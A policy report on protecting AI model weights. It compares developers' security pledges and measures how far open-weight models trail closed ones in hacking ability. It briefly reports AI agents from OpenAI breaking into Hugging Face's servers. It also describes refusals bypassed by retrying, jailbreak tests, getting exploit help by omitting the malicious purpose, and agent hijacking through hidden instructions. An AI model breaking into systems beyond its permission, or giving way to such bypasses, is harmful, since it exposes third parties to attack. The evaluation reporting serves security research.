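# Open-weight releases, non-signatory developers and the value of shared AI security floors

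## What a shared security floor is and what it is meant to prevent

A security floor is a minimum standard that several AI developers agree to meet when protecting their models and the computer systems that hold them. It mainly protects a model's weights, the numbers set during training. AI companies began to publish policies with such protections in September 2023. These policies mostly cover frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Since July 2025, the European Union has also offered developers a common text to sign. Some capable developers have signed nothing, and others publish their weights for anyone to download.

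### Why a copy of the weights is the whole model

A language model is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the calculation and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the output. Those numbers hold everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the numbers and the computers to run the model has the same model as the developer and can alter it.

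Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the calculation fits together, but an engineer can leave with it memorized, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the weights.

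Weights are also easier to guard than most of what a developer knows. The file runs to terabytes, so copying it takes time and leaves traces, and few people who work with a model need to read the whole file. In a follow-up report, RAND describes research ideas, which it calls algorithmic insights, as much harder to contain because they are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

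### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service it controls. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. People often call open-weight models "open-source", but usage varies. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reserves "open-source" for models whose source code is public, and counts Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as both open-weight and open-source. F5 Labs researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) say Chinese open-weight models are not open-source, partly because their developers mostly do not disclose the training data. The distinction between open-weight and open-source hardly matters for theft and misuse, since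 the weights are enough to run and alter a model.

Publishing weights has advantages. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that users can run the model privately, adapt it, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw, and that some safety research needs direct access to the weights. Open weights also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff turned to open-weight models for part of the investigation because the safeguards on closed models misclassified their reverse engineering as an attack.

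A developer that runs its own service can monitor use, ban users, fix weaknesses as they are found and take the model down. Once it releases the weights, it can do none of this to copies on other people's machines. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the released weights, but anyone who has them can often undo it easily. Sometimes they don't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

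### What a floor asks of a developer

The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI models (AI Office, 2025) is a detailed public example of a shared security floor. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it commit to adequate protection against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Signing is voluntary and offers a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, whose obligations apply to providers whether or not they sign.

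An appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists the concrete measures. Signatories keep a register of every device and location that stores the model weights, and set up alerts for copying to any device they don't manage. They encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into non-persistent memory. They authorise only the people and software that need access, and review the list at least every six months. Employees and contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights undergo background checks. Outside reviewers and hired attackers test whether the measures work.

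One of the measures, output rate limiting, caps how fast data can leave a machine, so a file as large as a model's weights takes a long time to steal. If a machine holding one terabyte of weights can send out no more than one megabyte a second, a thief needs over eleven days of unbroken transfer to get the whole file, which gives the security team time to notice. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it incredibly useful, while others thought it ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate work.

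The level of security that the European floor requires depends partly on the signatory. Each signatory writes its own "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to withstand. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outsiders, but whether it covers foreign intelligence services depends on which further threats the developer expects. Signatories may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Two companies can therefore both comply and still differ considerably in how well they are protected against theft.

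### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary for comparing such protections comes from RAND's 2024 report, for which RAND interviewed 32 experts. The report lists 38 ways of attacking a developer to get at its weights and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should probably defeat.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
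| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights on servers only, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers of defence |
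| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

Experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a leading state that had made a theft its priority. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. It offered the levels as information for security teams and said explicitly that they were not a compliance standard.

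No single standard had replaced them by 2026. The EU code mentions the RAND report as relevant guidance but doesn't require any particular level. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, which studies and evaluates frontier models, documents how company policies vary. Google DeepMind tied its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection, to RAND's scale. Microsoft and Anthropic used their own terms to describe the attackers they meant to withstand. Some of the policies that METR compared have since changed.

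The most ambitious successor, the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), translates RAND's top security level, SL5, into additions to NIST SP 800-53, a widely used catalogue of security controls. It is designed to counter attackers comparable to a thousand experts with years to spend and up to a billion dollars. Model weights would be kept in enclaves on a network with no outside connection, behind physical limits on bandwidth, and staff would pass through five grades of vetting. The draft also covers sabotage and the protection of research that would help an adversary build a comparable model. It is meant to let laboratories reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

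### From a theft to a harm

The harm that a floor should prevent comes at the end of a sequence that starts when a hacker, an employee or an intelligence service gets the weights out. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

Monitoring and user bans work only on the developer's service, so they don't apply to a stolen copy of the model, and the thief can weaken the model's remaining refusals with further training. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It could ban and report those accounts because Claude ran on its own closed system, but people using a stolen copy would have had no accounts to ban.

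The consequences of a theft depend on who holds the stolen model. Criminals or terrorists might use it for cyberattacks or for help with a biological weapon, the two kinds of misuse that company policies mention most often. A state might do the same with far more computing power and expertise. A rival developer, or a government backing one, might use the model to catch up. Thiergart and colleagues give this last possibility particular weight because they expect models that can automate AI research to be worth more inside a laboratory than as a product. Whoever steals such a model could use it to help develop the next one.

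The evidence gets weaker with each step in this sequence. Attackers have used the vast majority of RAND's 38 methods against real targets, and testers routinely bypass the safeguards of open-weight models. Mass harm from a stolen model is still a forecast, which is why most company policies tie their strongest protections to capabilities that models have not yet reached. The case for focusing on theft is that the later steps require few resources and nobody can recall a stolen copy.

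### If an equal model is free next door

All of this assumes that the thief could not get an equally good model elsewhere. Nobody disputes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, and RAND itself says so. The EU code goes further: under the AI Office's text, its security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The objection to security floors extends this reasoning to models that are roughly as good, on the grounds that securing a model does little if a thief can download a comparable one.

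Muffett's *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, a reply to RAND, makes the bluntest case against securing weights. He compares them to the source code of Unix, the operating system that AT&T licensed to universities under severe restrictions from the 1970s. People copied the code anyway, and by about 1995 Linux, a free substitute, had made the secrecy irrelevant. He writes that RAND's recommendations would suit a corporate strategy document but not something as big as frontier weights, and that a company does better to give its work away and innovate faster than its competitors. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because by Muffett's own dates the substitute took some twenty years to arrive, and his argument about commercial leadership does not address what a criminal could do with the code in the meantime.

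Published weights and non-signatory developers both support the objection, but they weaken different parts of the case for a floor. Published weights mainly weaken the argument about criminals, because a gang that could never break into a frontier laboratory can still download an open-weight model, however well other companies protect theirs. Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 consistently outperforms some frontier closed models, though it still trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the company's own assessment is even roughly right, a good deal of capability is already public, and no security measure can protect it.

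A capable developer that has not signed may keep its weights closed but guard them badly. A spy service that fails to steal from a signatory can then try that developer instead, in which case the floor has moved the theft rather than prevented it. If the government where the developer operates wants the model, it may not need to steal it. RAND warns that companies are much harder to secure where the local intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil. Capable non-signatories also weaken the argument about rivals, because a competitor that already has equally capable models gains little from stealing.

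### The case for locking the door anyway

The opposite intuition is that openly available models are not, or not yet, as capable as the best closed ones. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, the most capable models have always been closed, with open-weight models following some months behind. Those months give defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities without the safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also describes a brief "defender's window" and urges governments to require developers to secure their systems. OpenAI has a commercial interest in closed models, but AISI, a government body, describes the same mechanism.

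On this view, the theft of a model does the most damage just after a large jump in capability. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen since it began testing, and AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would match them. A copy stolen then would have given the thief hacking abilities that no downloadable model had, before defenders had time to use those abilities themselves.

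Comparisons between public models also leave out unreleased ones. The EU's measures and the wording of California's law apply mainly to unreleased weights. A laboratory's best model may be one that no outsider has tested, and an intruder in its network can steal it.

A developer that publishes weights can test the model first and withhold it if the results are bad. Theft also removes that choice, which is most likely to matter for the models a careful developer would have withheld. The theft of those models could still cause harm even though other companies have published less dangerous ones.

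Even the argument that one developer's security achieves little on its own can support a shared floor. In the policy that METR quotes, Google DeepMind recommended SL4 for models able to fully automate the work of its own AI researchers, and added that the frontier AI field as a whole would have to adopt it.

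## Which developers are outside the pledges

Google DeepMind wanted all frontier developers to adopt its strictest recommendation, but no existing pledge covers them all. By late 2026, developers could join two international pledges that deal with model weights: the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the EU's Code of Practice. Six American companies have also signed a White House accord, and Chinese companies have made separate commitments, but neither text, as published or reported, addresses weight theft. The US government also reviews some closed models before release, on terms it has not published.

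Few large developers have signed every pledge they could join. Meta signed the Seoul commitments and the White House accord but not the EU code, while Microsoft signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code but not the accord. Moonshot is not listed as a signatory to any of them.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), mentions weights twice. Signatories promise to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", and to publish a safety framework, which should explain how they will put robust security controls on unreleased weights. The
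 commitments don't specify a level of security or which attackers it should withstand, and each company reports on its own progress.

The promise covers only unreleased weights, so a company that guards a model until release day and then lets everyone download it has kept the promise. Another clause limits publication by committing signatories not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below certain thresholds. The companies define those thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments.

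The first 16 signatories included the leading American laboratories and France's Mistral, but only one Chinese frontier developer, Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described voluntary commitments as a way of "creating a floor" and called the absence of Chinese firms a substantial limitation. A month later, MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, were joining. The UK government last updated its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), that month. DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed in November 2025, according to a table by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Moonshot, Xiaomi and Thinking Machines, a startup launched by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, are also not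 among the twenty signatories.

Signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, but many did not. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published safety policies, all from companies on the Seoul list. Eight signatories had none: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. Every policy except that of the South Korean company Naver includes measures to protect weights. By METR's count, 11 of the 20 signatories had therefore told the public how they would protect their weights.

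Sources disagree on whether Z.ai has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's November table recorded one as published, but the institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 found none. The later finding agrees with METR's list and is consistent with the harsher verdict in AI Frontiers' 2025 commentary *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

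The standards that companies have published for protecting weights differ a good deal. xAI claims protection sufficient against "a motivated non-state actor", which leaves out foreign intelligence services. Nvidia says it will at first limit access to a frontier model's weights to essential personnel. Meta promises to protect its riskiest models from theft as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". All three statements count equally toward METR's total of eleven.

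### Who signed the EU code

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to much more than publishing a policy, since they accept the detailed security measures in its Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which commits it to the same measures for protecting model weights as the full signatories. It must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules.

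Fewer companies have taken on security obligations than have signed the code, because its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, signed the whole code, but that chapter would have little effect on it unless it built a far more powerful model.

Meta, Nvidia, Thinking Machines and all the Chinese developers are missing from the list. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act. The Commission has not confirmed a signature from any of the others, but that doesn't establish that they refused.

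### The White House accord and the unpublished review

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists several executives who attended the meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

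Each signatory promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole process. The cybersecurity terms address attacks by the models themselves. Companies are to watch for dangerous hacking abilities and make sure that their models don't break into other systems, a concern that OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent incidents had made pressing. The terms quoted at length in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* include no promise to stop anyone from stealing the weights.

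The accord might still become a security floor. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could add the protection of weights. For now, they have no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Basu (2026) summarized part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

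It is unclear whether the US government's voluntary review of new models asks for better protection of weights, because the White House has no plans to publish its terms. Fortune (2026) reported in August that only the companies that might take part would know the details. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended a meeting on the draft, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google to the list. Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) describes government testing up to 30 days before release, with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether those requirements bind the developers or the officials who handle their models.

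According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the review examines certain closed frontier models for cyber risk and reportedly does not cover open models so far. This scope is odd because nobody can recall published weights, so open models need a check before release more than closed ones do.

### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Z.ai, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of the country's AI Industry Alliance. The English translation, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), lists several signatories under unfamiliar names. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", a literal rendering of its Chinese name, and MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu Technology. Moonshot and Xiaomi are not among these first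 signatories.

The companies promise to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be open about their models' limits and support safety research. These commitments differ from the Seoul ones on the protection of weights, although AI Frontiers' commentary says the two sets closely mirror each other. The text never mentions weights. The nearest promises are to encrypt operational data, control access to it to protect business secrets, and run regular penetration tests, in which hired hackers probe the company's systems. Together, these measures would probably make a company's weights harder to steal. The signatories also say they will disclose their safety and security measures, but they do not promise a framework with thresholds of the kind the Seoul text requires.

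The omission is understandable for companies that expect to publish their models' weights. The signatories promise "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", so they plainly had releases in mind, and a developer that plans to release its weights gains little from pledging to secure them. Official priorities are also consistent with the omission. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, while regulators focus on information security and politically sensitive content rather than catastrophic misuse.

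Developers' practices have started to change without any new pledge on weights. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and, in October, curbs on using Moonshot's Kimi for offensive hacking.

### Fifteen developers compared

The table separates the two pledges that cover weights from the two that don't. Its fourth column follows METR's December 2025 list, so "not listed" means METR knew of no published policy from that developer. The developer may still have good security, or may have published one since.

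| Developer | Pledges that cover weights | Other pledges | Published standard for weight security | Publishes weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seoul, EU | White House | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Seoul, EU | White House | Yes | Some (gpt-oss) |
| Google | Seoul, EU | White House | Yes | Some (Gemma) |
| xAI | Seoul, EU (Safety and Security chapter only) | White House | Yes | Some older Grok models |
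| Microsoft | Seoul, EU | None | Yes | Some (Phi) |
| Meta | Seoul | White House | Yes | Some (Llama, Muse Glimmer) |
| Nvidia | Seoul | White House | Yes | Yes (Nemotron) |
| Mistral | Seoul, EU | None | Not listed | Yes, many models |
| Z.ai | Seoul | Chinese | Not listed | Yes (GLM) |
| MiniMax | Seoul | Chinese | Not listed | Yes |
| DeepSeek | None | Chinese | Not listed | Yes |
| Alibaba | None | Chinese | Not listed | Yes, many Qwen models |
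| Moonshot | None | None | Not listed | Yes (Kimi) |
| Xiaomi | None | None | Not listed | Yes (MiMo) |
| Thinking Machines | None | None | Not listed | Yes |

Five of the fifteen have joined neither pledge that covers weights, and all five publish models for download. These companies are well known. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai.

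### Signing, guarding and publishing are separate decisions

The table shows that companies that signed pledges also release model weights. Of the six companies that signed the White House accord, only Anthropic has never released the weights of a major language model. OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, Google publishes its Gemma models, most recently Gemma 4, and Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026. These releases don't break a promise to protect unreleased weights, and the companies keep their most capable models closed. But a signatory's release makes capabilities public just as an outsider's does. The difference should be that a Seoul signatory checks the model against its thresholds first, as it promised to do. Z.ai, which made that promise, released GLM-5.2 without publishing a safety framework for it, according to The Next Web.

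A missing signature is also weak evidence of how well a company protects its unreleased models. Microsoft did not join the White House accord, but it promises in its own policy to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, encrypt their weights and have outside testers simulate a theft. Meta rejected the EU code but has a written security standard. There is little evidence about the Chinese companies outside the pledges. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with a safety strategy that involves both its Qwen model team and its security team, which suggests some capacity to protect weights but doesn't show that Alibaba uses it for that purpose. A company with valuable unreleased models also has commercial reasons to guard them, whether or not it has promised to.

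Signing a pledge is a poor indicator of a company's overall safety practice, according to the institute's grades. Its panel of seven experts gave Alibaba, which has signed neither international pledge, 0.87 on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI got 0.65 and Mistral 0.33, though both have signed the Seoul commitments and accepted the EU's security chapter. The grades cover many topics, from whistleblowing to military use, so they can't be used to rank the companies' defences against theft.

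Companies also decide model by model whether to publish weights, and their choices can change over time. Meta was for years the best-known American publisher of open weights through its Llama models. It kept Muse Spark, which succeeded Llama 4 in April 2026, closed, then published the weights of Muse Glimmer four months later. Once a publisher withholds its best model's weights, the security of its servers matters in a way it didn't before. Meta's policy allows for this by making security for moderate-risk models depend on the release strategy.

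### One open publisher, one closed outsider

A developer outside the pledges does much more damage to a shared security floor if it publishes its weights than if it keeps them closed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five signatories hold equally capable closed models, and each has a 4% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. A better floor that halves each company's risk reduces this to about 10%.

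If a sixth developer has an equally capable closed model, no pledge, and poor security that gives it a 20% chance of losing its weights, the chance that at least one copy gets out is about 35% under the old floor and 28% under the better one. The outsider raises the overall risk, but the signatories' extra effort still achieves four fifths of the reduction it achieved without the outsider. More generally, if the outsider's chance of losing its weights is *q*, the signatories keep a share of 1 − *q* of the benefit. For a developer that publishes its weights, *q* is 1, and the benefit disappears for any capability the published model has.

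The calculation assumes independence, so it overstates the benefit of a security floor when the floor merely moves a theft to a badly guarded outsider. But some thieves want a particular company's model or the research around it, and would not accept an outsider's as a substitute.

The calculation also treats every loss as equal, although a theft usually puts the model into far fewer hands than a release does. An intelligence service that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, and a criminal gang may prefer not to share it with competitors. A theft has the same effect as a release only if the thief publishes the files. The five developers in the table all publish their models, but some others outside the pledges do not. ByteDance has mostly kept its leading Doubao models closed, and it appears on neither the Seoul list nor the EU's, though its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine,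 signed the Chinese commitments.

The same difference determines what a new signature would achieve. If a closed outsider joins a pledge and tightens its security, thieves have one fewer easy target, and each further company that joins helps a little more. An open publisher, however, can promise to protect its unreleased weights and keep releasing models as before, as MiniMax's place on the Seoul list shows. Only a decision to withhold a model would make a difference. Since DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, Xiaomi and others all release models, persuading one of them to stop would keep a capability out of public hands only if none of the others had reached it.

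## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The estimates differ partly because testers measured different abilities, and partly because there are several ways to convert a score gap into months.

### How to compute a lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models over time using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model on a common scale. The index uses item response theory, a method from exam marking that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which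 determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model of capability *C* should score about σ(*s*(*C* − *D*)) on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *s*, where σ is the S-shaped curve σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Fitting this formula to the known results gives a capability for each model, even when the models were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

In May 2026, Epoch AI used the index to calculate a lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, and it averaged four months over the period.

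Epoch's estimate of the lag depends heavily on what counts as "not significantly better". ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch re-estimated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. Under this rule, an open-weight model can count as level when it is probably still weaker. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

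On 28 May, the last day of the period, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so under the strict rule the lag was at least 191 days, or a little over six months. On 20 April, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, the same comparison gave 153 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. A test that compares release dates therefore measures the lag near its lowest point, while Epoch's average includes the weeks between releases.

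Epoch also found that open-weight models were on average 8 ECI points below the frontier (90% interval: 7 to 11), about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch's trend analysis, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months, and the interval runs from six months to a little over nine. This estimate agrees well with the strict figure of six months. The four-month figure is lower mainly because it uses the generous rule, and it is better read as the shortest plausible lag given the data.

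### Government tests of hacking ability

In July 2026, AISI compared two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with older closed models on 70 narrow hacking tasks. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight usually need ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

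AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability.

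The lag on the network was longer than on the narrow tasks, but AISI treats it as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't sustain a long plan. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) connects the result to a broader impression that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

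Together, the two tests showed a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag on hacking had shortened.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result for the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Overall, GLM-5.2 was closer to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it. CAISI based the overall comparison on 15 benchmarks and 35 models, using a simpler form of item response theory in which questions differ only in difficulty. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that its setup was not lowering the model's performance.

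DeepSeek V4-Pro's estimated lag varies more, from five months to about eight depending on the task. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) reports that in May CAISI put the model about eight months behind the frontier on tests of hacking, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics. AISI's tests put it five months behind on narrow hacking tasks and more than seven months behind on the simulated network.

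Shortly after these assessments, the two institutes tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives scores rather than a lag in months. One benchmark, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, called exploits. It covers 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choice on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

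On "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network has no active defenders and sets off no alarms, so a well-run company would be harder to break into.

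Another measure of hacking ability is how long a human expert would need to do the tasks a model can complete. 4o4 AI, summarising an issue of Clark's newsletter, describes a study that used 291 tasks with time estimates from ten security professionals. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5, an earlier model than GLM-5.2, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, within the range AISI later found.

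### Lower prices and weaker refusals

Open-weight models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at 28 cents. AISI didn't use the developers' own services for the open-weight models, so actual costs may differ. An attacker who can afford many more attempts may partly make up for using a weaker model.

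Most people can't run these models at home, despite their low prices. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, and needs far more memory than a personal computer has. Smaller open-weight models are further behind. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

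The safeguards on open-weight models did little to stop the testers. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly in reverse engineering, but the testers overcame these refusals by trying again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint tests.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose that CAISI gave it, even when the testers added publicly available jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round refusals). But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked it to build an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. A criminal could therefore get help by leaving out the reason for the request.

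GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI measured how fully the model complied but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result can't show how much the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document to take over a model working for someone else. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI searched automatically for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as American closed models. This resistance protects users from outsiders but doesn't prevent users from misusing the model themselves.

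CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only prompts and did not remove the refusal training. The lag in months therefore measures what a model can do and gives little indication of how readily it will comply with harmful requests.

### Public benchmarks and private ones

Developers' own results usually suggest a much shorter lag, or none. In August 2026, Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two months later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's Cyber-ECI, which combines many hacking benchmarks, but that it only matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

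Both results can be right, because CyberGym no longer separates the best models well. It contains 1,507 old software flaws, and a model has to write code that makes the flawed program crash. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the flaw descriptions are too vague to work from, and suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated, with top models already near the highest achievable score. A small lead on a saturated benchmark is weak evidence of greater ability. On ExploitBench, which is harder, GLM-5.3 scored below both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Z.ai's own tests.

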